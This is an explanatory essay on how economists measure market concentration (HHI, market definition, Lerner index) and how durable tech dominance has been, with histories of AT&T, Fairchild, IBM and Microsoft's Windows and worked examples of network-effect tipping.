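# Wealth and power in large technology firms: the record of Silicon Valley and what it implies for advanced AI

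## What concentration means and how it is measured

Silicon Valley is the strip of towns between San Francisco and San Jose, California, where much of the American chip, computer and internet business developed. People also use the name for the American technology industry as a whole. The wider sense includes Intel, Apple, Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia, in the valley itself; the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, in San Francisco; and Microsoft and Amazon, in and around Seattle. Firms from this industry have come to dominate one new market after another, and their founders now hold most of the largest fortunes in the United States. Does success in a new technology give a few firms and people lasting wealth and power, or only a decade or two of it before the next technology arrives?

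"Concentration", the degree to which a few firms or people hold most of something, can refer to a firm's share of a market, its market power (its ability to keep prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow), the wealth of its owners, or their political influence. These often go together, but each can occur without the rest. An airline that is alone on a route between two small cities has a 100 percent share, but it has little room to raise fares if other airlines could start flying the route next week. A café with devoted regulars has a tiny share of its city's coffee sales but can still charge well above the cost of one more cup, though the owner may barely cover the rent. Someone who inherits a billion dollars in government bonds is rich without selling anything. An association of retired people can influence votes in Congress although its members are neither wealthy nor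 in business.

### Market shares and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The simplest measure of concentration in a market is the combined share of its largest firms, usually the top four. Syverson (2019) points out in *Macroeconomics and Market Power* that much of this measure's appeal is that it requires only sales figures. But it doesn't reflect how the combined share is divided among those firms. The top-four share is 100 percent whether four firms have 25 percent each or one has 85 percent and the other three have 5 percent each.

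Economists and regulators therefore often prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in the market. For three firms with 50, 30 and 20 percent:

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

Ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000. A single firm with the whole market gives the maximum, 10,000, and many tiny firms give a figure near zero. In the first example, squaring puts most of the weight on the largest firm, which accounts for 2,500 of the 3,800 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, so 3,800 is equivalent to about 2.6 equal firms.

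The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both review mergers, use the HHI to decide which mergers to treat as suspect. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the two agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Markets from 1,000 to 1,800 are moderately concentrated, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, and a market of six scores 1,667. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. The companies can try to rebut this presumption.

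A merger between firms with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, because the firms contribute a² + b² before the merger and (a + b)² afterwards. ProMarket (2024) gives the example of a market where one firm has 30 percent, three have 15, two have 10 and one has 5, for an HHI of 1,800. If a 15 percent firm buys a 10 percent firm, the index rises by 300 to 2,100, and the presumption applies. It would not have applied under the previous guidelines, from 2010, which set the thresholds at an HHI of 2,500 and an increase of 200, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes. The 2023 guidelines returned to the thresholds of 1982. These thresholds are conventions and do not bind the courts, although judges have often cited them. In February 2025 the FTC announced that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect.

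These thresholds apply only to mergers. They create no presumption against a firm that reaches 90 percent of a market by selling a better product, however high the HHI.

### Where a market ends

All of these measures depend on which sales are counted as part of the market, and that choice can greatly change the result. For example, dentists might spend $100 million a year on appointment software, $80 million of it with a firm named Alder and $20 million with its rival Birch. Alder then has 80 percent of the market, and the HHI is 6,800. If the market also includes appointment software for doctors, vets and opticians, total sales might be $400 million, with five other firms holding 15 percent each. Alder's share drops to 20 percent and the HHI to 1,550, even though Alder's business hasn't changed.

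One common way to choose between the two boundaries is the hypothetical monopolist test, which the Department of Justice's *Market Definition* sets out in detail. Under this test, dental appointment software is a market if a single company that owned all of it would gain by raising the price by a small but significant amount, often 5 percent. That would mean dentists have no good alternative. If so many dentists would switch to the doctors' version that the increase would lose money, the boundary is too narrow.

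Suppose a subscription costs $100 a month and the company spends $20 a month to serve each customer. A 5 percent price increase raises the monthly profit on each remaining customer from $80 to $85, so the company gains unless it loses more than about 5.9 percent of its customers (5 divided by 85). This threshold is low because the margin is high. But the Department argues that a high margin is normally a sign that customers are not very sensitive to price, so the predicted loss is small as well. A low threshold therefore does not by itself show that a high-margin product such as software belongs to a wide market.

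The test also covers worse quality or other terms, so it can apply to a search engine or social network that charges its users nothing. If a firm is already dominant, the test can make the market look wider than it is, because the firm may have raised its price as far as customers will accept, and a further increase would drive them to poor substitutes. When the agencies assess dominance, they can therefore start from the terms that a more competitive market would produce. The test can also identify a narrow market inside a broad one, so Alder could claim 20 percent of the broad market while a regulator put its share of the narrow one at 80 percent, and both would be correct.

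National statistics seldom follow such boundaries, because statisticians sort firms by industry code. The OECD gives the example of an industry code that contains ten separate markets, each with its own monopolist. If the markets are of equal size, the top three firms have 30 percent of the industry, and it looks quite competitive. National figures can also overstate concentration. Syverson observes that when a restaurant chain opens in many towns, national concentration tends to rise even if each town now has one more place to eat.

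### Markups and the Lerner index

Market power is the ability to influence prices, so economists would rather compare prices with costs directly. The markup is the ratio of a product's price to its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The Lerner index, which Abba Lerner published in 1934, is price minus marginal cost, divided by price. A roll of film that sells for $10 and has a marginal cost of $5 has a markup of 2 and a Lerner index of 0.5. In textbook perfect competition, price equals marginal cost, so the markup is 1 and the Lerner index is 0.

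For a firm that sells one product at the price that maximises its profit, the Lerner index equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales the firm would lose if it raised its price 1 percent. The less readily customers leave, the higher the index. In a 1995 case against Eastman Kodak, the government's economist estimated that the elasticity for Kodak's film was 2 and concluded that the film sold for twice its short-run marginal cost. The Department of Justice argued that Kodak was therefore earning monopoly profits. *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power* (Elzinga and Mills, 2011) recounts that the court disagreed because Kodak had enormous expenses that short-run marginal cost leaves out.

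Software brings out the problem more sharply. Suppose a firm spends $90 million writing a program and $1 delivering each copy, and sells ten million copies at $10. Its markup is 10 and its Lerner index is 0.9, and it makes no profit whatever: the $100 million in revenue just covers the $90 million and the $10 million. If it sells twenty million copies at the same price, the markup is still 10, but the profit is now $90 million. Syverson (2024), in *Markups and Markdowns*, gives the general relationship:

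markup = (average cost ÷ marginal cost) ÷ (1 − profit as a share of revenue)

The markup is 10 ÷ 1 in the first case and 5.5 ÷ 0.55 in the second, so it is 10 in both. If the firm priced at marginal cost, it could never recover the $90 million in development costs. A high markup can cover such costs or go to the owners, and one has to look at profits and costs to know which.

Marginal cost is also very hard to observe. Researchers can infer the markup from estimates of demand, as in the Kodak case, or from an input that the firm can adjust freely. If 1 percent more of that input yields 0.6 percent more output, and the firm spends 40 percent of its revenue on it, the markup is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. This second method assumes that the firm minimises its costs and has no power over the input's price. It also requires data on physical output, but most datasets record only revenue. Syverson, drawing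 on a 2021 result by Bond and colleagues, explains that using revenue in place of output gives exactly 1 for any profit-maximising firm, whatever its true markup.

### Why concentration is not the same as market power

The markup is hard to compute, but in one standard model the HHI, which is easy to compute, is a reliable stand-in for it. In this model, called the Cournot model, firms sell an identical product and each chooses how much to make. The average Lerner index, weighted by market share, then equals the HHI (with shares written as fractions) divided by the elasticity of demand in the whole market. With an elasticity of 2, the market split 50-30-20 has an average Lerner index of 0.19, and the market of ten equal firms has one of 0.05.

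Other standard models give the opposite result. Syverson describes one in which firms have different costs and sell somewhat different products. If a price-comparison website makes it easier for buyers to switch, margins fall, the high-cost firms close, and the lowest-cost producers pick up more of the sales. Concentration rises because competition has become tougher, and consumers are better off. The surviving firms' average profit also rises, because they sell much more while earning less on each sale, so higher profits are not a sign of weaker competition here. Syverson concludes that concentration is a result of competition and that one cannot tell whether a rise in it is bad news without knowing more about the industry.

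This seems right, so a figure such as "90 percent of the market" should be treated as a reason to investigate market power rather than proof of it. In *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?*, Basu (2019) presents the recent interest in markups as an attempt to avoid this ambiguity, but economists also dispute the trend in markups. The OECD advises competition authorities to use several methods because none is clearly the best.

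### What keeps rivals out

A firm has economies of scale when its cost per unit falls as it produces more. The $90 million program costs $10 a copy at ten million copies and $5.50 at twenty million, so a newcomer with few customers starts at a serious disadvantage.

A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. For example, a messaging service is not much use to someone whose friends aren't on it, even if it has better software.

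Switching costs are the money, time or data a customer loses by moving to a rival. A dentist who would have to re-enter ten years of patient records may stay with Alder even if Birch is cheaper.

A market is contestable when a credible threat of entry by rivals restrains even a dominant firm. Baumol (1982) built a theory of industry structure around this idea in *Contestable Markets*. In *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development*, Baumol and Lee describe the ideal case, a perfectly contestable market, in which entry and exit cost nothing, so a rival could enter, undercut the incumbent and leave without loss.

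The airline alone on its route is close to that ideal if rivals can easily get planes and airport gates. Most technology markets are further from it, because the $90 million is gone if the program fails. Strong network effects can tip a market to one product, as later happened with operating systems for personal computers. But the Department of Justice's *Guideline 6* says that technological transitions can make old barriers less relevant and leave established firms exposed for a time, while newcomers build network effects of their own. A dominant firm may respond by buying the newcomers, and the agencies pay particular attention to mergers at such moments.

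### Three tests of durability

None of the measures above establishes how long a position will last. Elzinga and Mills make this point about the Lerner index, which they regard as better evidence of a firm's discretion over its prices than of its ability to sustain monopoly prices. Durability needs its own tests, with separate ones for markets, firms and fortunes, because their lifespans can be very different.

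A firm's lead is durable if the same firm keeps leading the same market. Experts have not agreed on how many years this takes, and the merger guidelines do not set a number. Whether the lead survives a change of technology is probably a better test than any fixed period, because the barriers that protect the leader are weakest then. The result again depends on how the market is defined, since a firm can still lead in desktop software after losing its lead in software as a whole.

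A firm is durable if it stays among the largest, whichever markets it earns its money in. A firm that loses its original business can still be durable if it finds another one in time.

A fortune is durable when the same people or families keep their wealth and control, though they can keep one without the other. A founder who sells all their shares stays rich but gives up control, while a founder whose shares carry extra votes can give away most of their money and still run the company.

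Kodak shows how much the answers can differ. It led the American film market for most of the twentieth century, so its market position was durable. Then digital cameras destroyed that market, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Its founder, George Eastman, gave away most of his fortune before he died in 1932 and had no children. A shareholder who sold in 1990 and bought a broad index fund would have kept their fortune despite Kodak's collapse.

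## Large firms before the personal computer, 1900 to 1984

In 1880, George Eastman began the business that became Kodak, at the start of a period when many of the largest American manufacturers were founded. *Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) traced the origins of the largest American companies of 1917, 1955 and 2018. On all three lists, the manufacturers' founding dates cluster between 1880 and 1920.

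For 1917, Ma and colleagues used a historian's list of the 500 largest industrial companies (manufacturers and mining firms), ranked by assets because few companies then published their sales. For 1955, they used the first Fortune 500, which covered only industrial companies. For 2018, they used the Fortune 1000, which covers every sector and includes 388 industrial companies. They counted each company's age from when it started business, because a merger or a move to another state can change the date of incorporation. The median industrial company was 30 years old in 1917, 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018.

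Most of the individual companies changed, however. Of the 388 largest industrial companies of 1955, 21 percent were still on the list in 2018. (Ma gives a looser figure of about 30 percent in a Chicago Booth video.) Other companies on the 2018 list had bought a further 21 percent, and foreign firms had bought 22 percent. If companies drop out at a constant rate and 21 percent remain after 63 years, half of those remaining disappear every 28 years. That period rises to about 50 years if companies bought by American firms on the 2018 list count as survivors. This is generous, since it includes companies like Union Carbide, which Dow Chemical bought after accidents and poor results.

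The companies that replaced those that dropped off the list were often just as old. The 1955 list had 37 companies founded in the 1910s. Only nine of them remained in 2018, but the 2018 list still had 38 companies founded in that decade. Clorox, Harley-Davidson and Xerox all date from the early twentieth century but weren't among the largest companies in 1955.

Leading retailers and wholesalers lost their places at a similar rate to manufacturers. Only nine of the top 50 in the mid-1950s were still there in 2018. But the firms that replaced them were younger than in manufacturing. The leaders of the 1950s were largely grocery chains and department stores from around 1900, whereas the most common founding decades among the large retailers and wholesalers of 2018 were the 1960s to the 1980s. Manufacturing therefore differed mainly in that its leading firms kept coming from the same founding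 generation, and much less in how long individual firms stayed at the top.

### Why one generation lasted

Ma and colleagues explain this by a technology that rewards large scale, combined with learning by doing, in which a firm gets better at production as it gains experience. The pattern across the whole sector resembles the wave of entry and later shakeout that economists have described in single industries.

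In their model, a firm's output depends on its productivity z and its number of workers n. From 1860, new firms can also adopt a modern technology that uses capital, k:

traditional output = z × n^0.64

modern output = z × k^0.144 × n^0.64

Returns diminish with both technologies, so no firm grows without limit, but they diminish more slowly with the modern one. At given prices, the most profitable workforce is proportional to z^(1/0.36) for a traditional firm and z^(1/0.216) for a modern one. A firm twice as productive as another therefore employs about 7 times as many people with the traditional technology and about 25 times as many with the modern one.

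Adoption costs the equivalent of 27,000 units of labour in 1860 and 8,000 by 1899, when the median firm has about nine. Only about one entrant in a thousand is good enough to make adoption worthwhile. Ma and colleagues assume that existing firms cannot switch because their organisations are too rigid.

Learning then helps the early adopters stay ahead. It adds only 0.3 percent a year to productivity, but over a 40-year head start that comes to about 13 percent, which at modern scale means a workforce about 74 percent larger. Individual firms still grow or shrink by luck, which is why the names of the largest firms change. Without learning, the generation from around 1900 would no longer be the largest group by 2018. It also would not stand out if the cost of adoption fell over more than a century instead of 40 years. This could be why Germany has a similar generation of old manufacturers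 and Britain, where firms adopted modern methods more slowly, does not.

Two rival explanations, market growth and rising barriers to entry, fit the record less well. American manufacturing grew quickly until about 1970, but a model driven by market growth dates the dominant generation of firms to the 1960s. Rising barriers to entry protect every existing firm, including those founded well before 1880. A model with enough turnover to remove these older firms also removes almost every company on the 1955 list by 2018.

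Ma and colleagues fitted their preferred model to the median ages of 1955 and 2018, so its match with those figures is not evidence for it. Its roughly correct overlap between the two lists is more impressive, because they did not fit the model to that overlap. A model of this kind can only show that a mechanism would be sufficient. All the firms in the model take the market price as given, so its important implication for concentration is that a generation of firms can stay on top for a century without any market power.

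It is harder to tell whether the computer age has produced another such generation. Many of the large software and internet companies are classified as services, although industry codes classify Apple and Intel as manufacturers and Amazon as a retailer. One rough indicator is how fast the median age of large companies rises. It would rise by ten years per decade if the leaders were never replaced, and it would not rise at all if the mix of old and young companies were stable.

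| Largest companies | Period | Median age | Rise per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 1917–1955 | 30 to 57 | 7.1 years |
| Industrial | 1955–2018 | 57 to 98 | 6.5 years |
| Retail and wholesale | 1956–2018 | 62 to 75 | 2.1 years |
| Services | 1995–2018 | 31 to 43 | 5.2 years |

Services look more like manufacturing than retail here, but the evidence is weak because few large service companies existed before the 1970s. Companies in a young sector get older on average for a while, even if the sector later settles into the pattern of retail. Ma and colleagues think it will take several more decades to know which pattern services follow.

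### Bell's patents

The list lost half its members in 28 years, which is slow by the standards of electronics. In the mid-1950s RCA and Sylvania were leading American makers of vacuum tubes. Twenty years later the leaders in integrated circuits were Texas Instruments, Fairchild, National Semiconductor, Intel and Motorola. The tube makers' trouble began with the transistor, which researchers at Bell Labs invented in 1947. It was a small solid device that could replace a tube.

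Bell Labs was the research arm of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T). In the 1950s AT&T controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of the local ones. Its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, had over 90 percent of the market for telecommunications equipment. AT&T was the largest private corporation in the world by assets, and it also looked well placed to dominate the new electronics.

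In 1949 the federal government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Department of Defense, which depended on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied for AT&T, and the case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that has the force of a court order. The decree let AT&T keep Western Electric, but AT&T had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and license its existing patents free of charge to nearly everyone. RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse were excluded because they already had agreements to exchange patents with Bell. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all US patents then in force, and 58 percent of those 7,820 had their main use outside telecommunications.

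*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses citations in later patents to measure how much other inventors built on Bell's work. It compares 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others of the same year and technology class that had drawn the same number of citations before the lawsuit. The two groups drew similar numbers of citations until 1954, when AT&T offered to license its patents as part of a settlement. The Bell patents then drew more until about 1960, when the average one expired. Over five years, citations by other companies rose 17 percent, or by about 1,000. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 percent among large, old companies.

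None of the increase came in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. AT&T's local telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so other manufacturers had no way to reach customers and little use for the free patents. In the version published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting rise in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

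A 17 percent rise in citations would not by itself explain a new industry, and citations are a noisy measure because patent examiners add some of them. The transistor, which Bell began licensing widely in 1952 while the lawsuit was pending, is a stronger case. Watzinger and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who directly linked Bell's liberal licensing to the departures of two of its scientists, Gordon Teal to Texas Instruments and William Shockley to California.

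The ban on other businesses may have mattered at least as much as the free patents, because it spared new chip makers from competing with Western Electric for commercial customers. The comparison between patents cannot measure this effect, since the ban protected inventors in a given field whether they built on Bell's patents or on someone else's.

### Fairchild and the freedom to leave

Shockley, who had co-invented the transistor, set up a laboratory in Mountain View, California. In 1957 eight of his employees left to found Fairchild Semiconductor with money from Fairchild Camera and Instrument, an East Coast company. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik soon afterwards, and American aerospace firms suddenly wanted silicon transistors. The Computer History Museum describes Fairchild as an overnight success.

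The parent company used an option to buy out the eight founders in 1959, which left them with some money but no stake in what they were building. More than 30 chip start-ups appeared in the area during the 1960s, most of them spin-offs from Fairchild. Moore and Robert Noyce, two of the original eight, left in 1968 to start Intel. Fairchild lost ground in the 1970s, and the oil-services company Schlumberger bought it in 1979. Many of the spin-offs failed, but the Computer History Museum notes that their talented employees quickly found other work nearby.

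Silicon Valley's main rival was Route 128, a highway around Boston where many technology companies had grown up near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1959 Route 128 companies employed about 27,500 people in semiconductors and electronic components, compared with 10,000 in Silicon Valley. By 1980 employment had fallen to 19,000 on Route 128 and risen to 64,000 in Silicon Valley. AnnaLee Saxenian's book *Regional Advantage* (1994) attributes the reversal largely to culture. Silicon Valley's engineers changed jobs often, with turnover above 35 percent a year at its electronics firms in the 1970s, and took their know-how with them. Boston's companies made more of their own parts and expected employees to stay.

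*The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson 1999) argues that this culture had a legal cause. A non-compete agreement is an employee's promise not to join or start a competing business for some time after leaving. Massachusetts enforced these agreements, but California did not, under a rule from the 1870s that had nothing to do with technology. Every employer would like to hire its rivals' engineers while keeping its own, but if all employers hold their staff to non-competes, none of them benefits from the exchange of ideas. California's rule prevented this by making the agreements unenforceable for every employer.

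Job-hopping may not help an industry, since a company may invest less in research if employees can take the results elsewhere. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2003), in *Job Hopping in Silicon Valley*, modelled when the gains are likely to outweigh this loss. Suppose that the quality of a new component is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A computer maker that designs its own component can expect a quality of 50. If it can pick the best from S independent suppliers, it can expect 100 × S ÷ (S + 1), which is 80 with four suppliers and 90 with nine. The advantage is greatest where a component could be improved a great deal but nobody knows how, as in computers at the time.

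In the 2005 version of their paper, Fallick and colleagues report that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Other Californian computer clusters had similarly high rates, which suggests that state law contributed. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than other Americans, so the law alone cannot have been enough to raise mobility.

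Michigan provides a better test of cause and effect. It had refused to enforce non-compete agreements since 1905, but its legislature repealed the ban in 1985, apparently by accident, while revising antitrust law. An earlier study found that inventors in the state became 8 percent less likely to change employers after the repeal. Yet Carlino (2021), in *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?*, found no effect on the rate at which new businesses appeared. In some of his comparisons, start-ups created more jobs, perhaps because employers invest more when their staff cannot easily leave. The gain was not statistically significant when he compared Michigan with a weighted mix of states that had followed a similar path before 1985. His start-up figures cover all private non-farm businesses, including restaurants, so they are weak evidence about chip makers.

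Spin-offs may also have caused the mobility more than they resulted from it. Cheyre, Klepper and Veloso (2015), in *Spinoffs and the Mobility of U.S. Merchant Semiconductor Inventors*, attribute much of the extra movement in Silicon Valley to hiring by new firms, and find the effect even before the industry had clustered there. Klepper (2007), in *Silicon Valley Chip off the Old Detroit Bloc*, draws a parallel with the early car industry, where Detroit's success was confined to spin-offs. But Detroit does not settle the legal question, because Michigan introduced its ban while its car industry was taking off.

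California's rule probably helped, but mainly because it applied to an industry where a few people with an idea could start a serious competitor. Fairchild's staff could do that in the 1960s because they could buy much of what a chip company needed. Leaving AT&T to start a telephone network would have been far harder.

### IBM and the mainframe

International Business Machines (IBM) held its lead for much longer. It had dominated punched-card machines before the Second World War, and its salespeople already knew the offices that would buy the first computers. By the 1960s it had roughly 70 percent of the American market for mainframes, the large central computers that banks, airlines and government departments used. That share alone contributes about 4,900 points to the HHI. Seven smaller rivals, which the press nicknamed the Seven Dwarfs, split most of the rest, and two of them, General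 Electric and RCA, gave up on mainframes in 1970 and 1971.

Much of IBM's strength came from switching costs. In 1964 it announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Customers who outgrew one machine could buy a larger one without rewriting their software, whereas moving to a rival's incompatible machine could mean rewriting all of it.

But System/360 was also modular. Its parts connected in standard ways, so other companies could make disk drives and memory that plugged into an IBM machine. Fallick and colleagues, drawing on work by Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, explain why IBM found these suppliers hard to discourage. Each extra design team IBM paid for would partly just reduce its other teams' chances of producing the best part, so IBM would stop at a few. An outside supplier had no reason to care about reducing other teams' chances.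 In 1970 Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of System/360, left to build whole computers that ran IBM's software.

IBM had always included programs and support in the price of its hardware. Independent software firms had trouble competing because customers had already paid for IBM's version. In December 1968, while the Department of Justice was investigating it, IBM said that it would begin to charge for them separately. This "unbundling" took effect in stages from 1969. The basic operating systems stayed free at first, but the change gave independent firms a price to compete with.

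In January 1969 the US government sued IBM, accusing it of monopolising general-purpose computers. Much of the argument was about how to define the market. IBM wanted to count many more kinds of equipment and many more sellers, which made its share far smaller. The trial did not begin until 1975 and was still going in January 1982, when the Department of Justice dropped the case as "without merit". On the same day AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became independent in January 1984. The government had also proposed breaking up AT&T's Bell System in 1949, but along a different line.

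By then the threat to IBM came from makers of smaller computers. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a Route 128 company founded by former MIT researchers in 1957, had built a large business in minicomputers, which were cheap enough for a laboratory or a single department to buy. Then the microprocessor put a computer's central circuits on one chip, and small firms such as Apple began selling personal computers.

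IBM responded with the IBM PC in August 1981. To get it out in about a year, a small team bought most of the parts from other companies, including a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. IBM also published the technical details so that others would make software and accessories. Microsoft kept the right to license its system to other manufacturers. The main obstacle to copying the PC was IBM's copyright on the BIOS, a short program that linked the operating system to the hardware. Compaq and others wrote their own programs to do the same job, and by 1983 they were selling machines that ran the same software as IBM's.

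Buyers could now switch from IBM to a compatible machine and keep all their programs. But nearly every compatible machine still needed Microsoft's operating system and an Intel-designed processor, so the switching costs that had protected IBM now protected Microsoft and Intel, two of its suppliers.

### How durable IBM was, and why

IBM still leads the mainframe market, and its lead there has outlasted several changes of technology. Its lead in computers as a whole lasted about three decades and ended with the shift to small machines. Which of these two markets matters depends on whether a personal computer is a substitute for a mainframe. Personal computers could not replace mainframes for a bank's central accounts, but they could for a growing share of other work.

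IBM has also lasted as a firm. It appeared on the first Fortune list in 1955, nearly collapsed in the early 1990s, moved further into services and software, and was still among the 50 largest American companies by revenue in 2018.

Thomas Watson, who took charge of IBM in 1914, was a hired manager. He and his son ran the company for most of the next 57 years but owned only a small part of it. For decades, the largest individual shareholder was Sherman Fairchild, who had inherited his stock from IBM's first chairman and whose camera company financed Fairchild Semiconductor. He died in 1971 without children and left most of his estate to charitable foundations, so neither family had both the wealth and the control by the time of the personal computer.

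Technical change seems to explain more of the turnover among electronics firms than antitrust does. The tube makers lost their market to the transistor, Fairchild lost ground to companies started by its former employees, and DEC built its business on minicomputers, which IBM had been slow to offer. The government never won its case against IBM, which kept its position in mainframes during the trial and after it ended.

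AT&T's rivals had free use of its patents and access to the same new components, yet its subsidiary Western Electric kept its hold on the telephone equipment market for many years because AT&T controlled the customers. New technology is much less dangerous to a firm in that position. The 1956 decree also kept AT&T from building a similar position in chips or computers, an effect that is easy to underrate because nothing visible happened as a result.

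The effect is less certain for IBM. Legal pressure very likely hastened unbundling, which helped software firms. The case was still open when IBM designed the PC, and this may have made its managers reluctant to demand exclusive rights to Microsoft's system. But they were also in a hurry and expected to make their money on hardware, which would have been enough to lead to the same contract.

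## Microsoft and the personal computer, 1985 to 2004

Microsoft's contract with IBM left it free to license its operating system, MS-DOS, to every company that copied the IBM PC, so it gained customers as the copies multiplied. MS-DOS required users to type commands. In 1985 Microsoft began selling Windows, which let them click on icons and menus with a mouse. Early versions ran on top of MS-DOS, so people could adopt Windows without giving up the programs they already owned. Ten years later, Windows 95 brought the PC close to the integrated design of Apple's Macintosh and was more popular than any earlier version.

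According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* (1999), Microsoft's share of operating systems for PCs with Intel-compatible processors was above 90 percent in every year of the preceding decade and reached at least 95 percent by its end. A 95 percent share alone contributes 9,025 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI).

In the government's antitrust case, Microsoft objected that the court had defined the market far too narrowly. Including Apple's Macintosh would have lowered Microsoft's share, but it would still have been above 80 percent. The court excluded the Macintosh based on the logic of the hypothetical monopolist test. If Windows accounts for $50 of the price of a $1,000 computer, a 10 percent increase in the price of Windows makes the computer $5 more expensive. Hardly anyone would buy a different kind of computer and a new set of programs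 to avoid paying the extra $5.

### The applications barrier to entry

Programs rely on the operating system for routine jobs such as displaying text, which they request through application programming interfaces (APIs). APIs differ from one system to another, so a program written for Windows does not run on a Macintosh until its developer adapts it. Because adapting a program is slow and expensive, developers wrote first for the system with the most users and often stopped there. Users in turn chose the system with the most programs. The court called this loop the applications barrier to entry.

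| Operating system | Applications | Position in the late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Over 70,000 | At least 95 percent of Intel-compatible PCs |
| Mac OS | Over 12,000 | Ran only on Apple's own, more expensive computers |
| IBM's OS/2 Warp | About 2,500 at its peak | Peaked at 10 percent of Intel-compatible PCs; IBM stopped courting developers in 1996 |
| BeOS | About 1,000 | About 750,000 users, nearly all of whom also had Windows |

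No single user needs 70,000 programs, and Microsoft argued that a rival could manage with far fewer. The District Court replied that buyers also care about having programs they might want later, a choice of programs in each category, and prompt new versions of their favourites.

IBM's failure is the most telling, because IBM had plenty of money and had once led the whole industry. It spent tens of millions of dollars to attract developers to OS/2 Warp and to copy some of the Windows APIs so that Windows programs would run on it. But Windows had thousands of APIs, and Microsoft kept adding more. Microsoft's new versions of Windows did not lack programs, because each could run those written for the old one. In 1995 IBM calculated that its PC business would lose between 70 and 90 percent of its sales if it did not install Windows 95.

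The barrier gave Microsoft considerable freedom to set prices. It could have charged $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98, but it chose $89 because an internal study identified that as the price that would bring in the most revenue. It charged IBM and Gateway, which had resisted some of its demands, more for Windows than it charged Compaq, Dell and Hewlett-Packard. The court could not determine whether Microsoft charged the full monopoly price. A price below that level would not have shown that Microsoft lacked market power, because a firm that expects to win nearly all future customers has reason to price low to bring more of them into the market.

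### How a market tips

The economists Katz and Shapiro had described markets like this in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), which modelled buyers who will pay more for a product if they expect more people to use it. More users make a telephone more useful directly, because there are more people to call, but they make a computer more useful mostly indirectly, by attracting more software. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, which can make it dominate. Several firms might have shared the same market if buyers had expected something different.

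A simplified version shows how the better product can lose. Suppose that

value to a user = quality + b × share

where "share" is the product's percentage of users and b is how much each percentage point adds to its value. An incumbent has a quality of 10 and a share of 90. An entrant has a quality of 14 and a share of 10. With b at 0.1:

incumbent: 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19

entrant: 14 + 0.1 × 10 = 15

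Anyone choosing alone does better with the incumbent, although the product would be worth 24 to each user if everyone chose the entrant and only 20 if everyone chose the incumbent. If b were 0.05, someone choosing alone would get 14.5 from either product, and if b were any lower, they would do better with the entrant.

With b at 0.1, the tipping point is an entrant share of 30 percent, where both products are worth 17. Below that share users drift back to the incumbent, above it they leave for the entrant, and either movement reinforces itself. If switching also takes time and trouble worth 2 to each user, the tipping point rises to 40 percent. Because buyers act on the share they expect, an entrant with very few users might still pass the tipping point by convincing enough people that it will.

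*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance can decide which side of the tipping point a market ends up on. In its model, people with different tastes arrive in random order and choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. A lucky run of early adopters can put one technology so far ahead that even people who would otherwise prefer the other choose it. The market may then be locked in to the worse technology, and nobody could have predicted the winner from the usual facts about supply and demand. IBM's choice of MS-DOS fits this account only loosely. It was a single decision with huge effects, but a decision by the largest computer company in the world is hard to call a small accident.

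Compatibility weakens the effect. If each product can run everything written for the other, both have a network of 100, and the entrant wins 24 to 20. Even one-way access to half of the incumbent's network would be enough for the entrant to win (14 + 0.1 × 55 = 19.5, against 19), which is why IBM tried to copy the Windows APIs. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes when it costs more than it is worth.

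Using two products at once also helps the entrant, though less obviously. If everyone keeps the incumbent and some people add the entrant, the incumbent's share stays at 100 percent and its product is worth 20. The entrant then needs 60 percent of users before it can replace the incumbent outright (14 + 0.1 × 60 = 20). That is more than the 30 percent it would otherwise need, but users can add the entrant without giving up the incumbent. BeOS tried this with little success, because running two operating systems on one computer is awkward and much harder than adding a web browser.

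### Do better products lose?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that other economists modelled network externalities badly and applied the idea too freely. In their view, ownership and contracts can deal with many of these effects. In the example, everyone would gain by switching together, so the entrant's owner has a reason to pay the first users to switch and earn the money back later.

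*Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999) also argues that better products often won. It compares magazine reviews with market shares. Microsoft's Excel and Word overtook the established leaders, Lotus 1-2-3 and WordPerfect, after reviewers began to rate them higher. Microsoft Money did not get better reviews than Quicken and failed to displace it.

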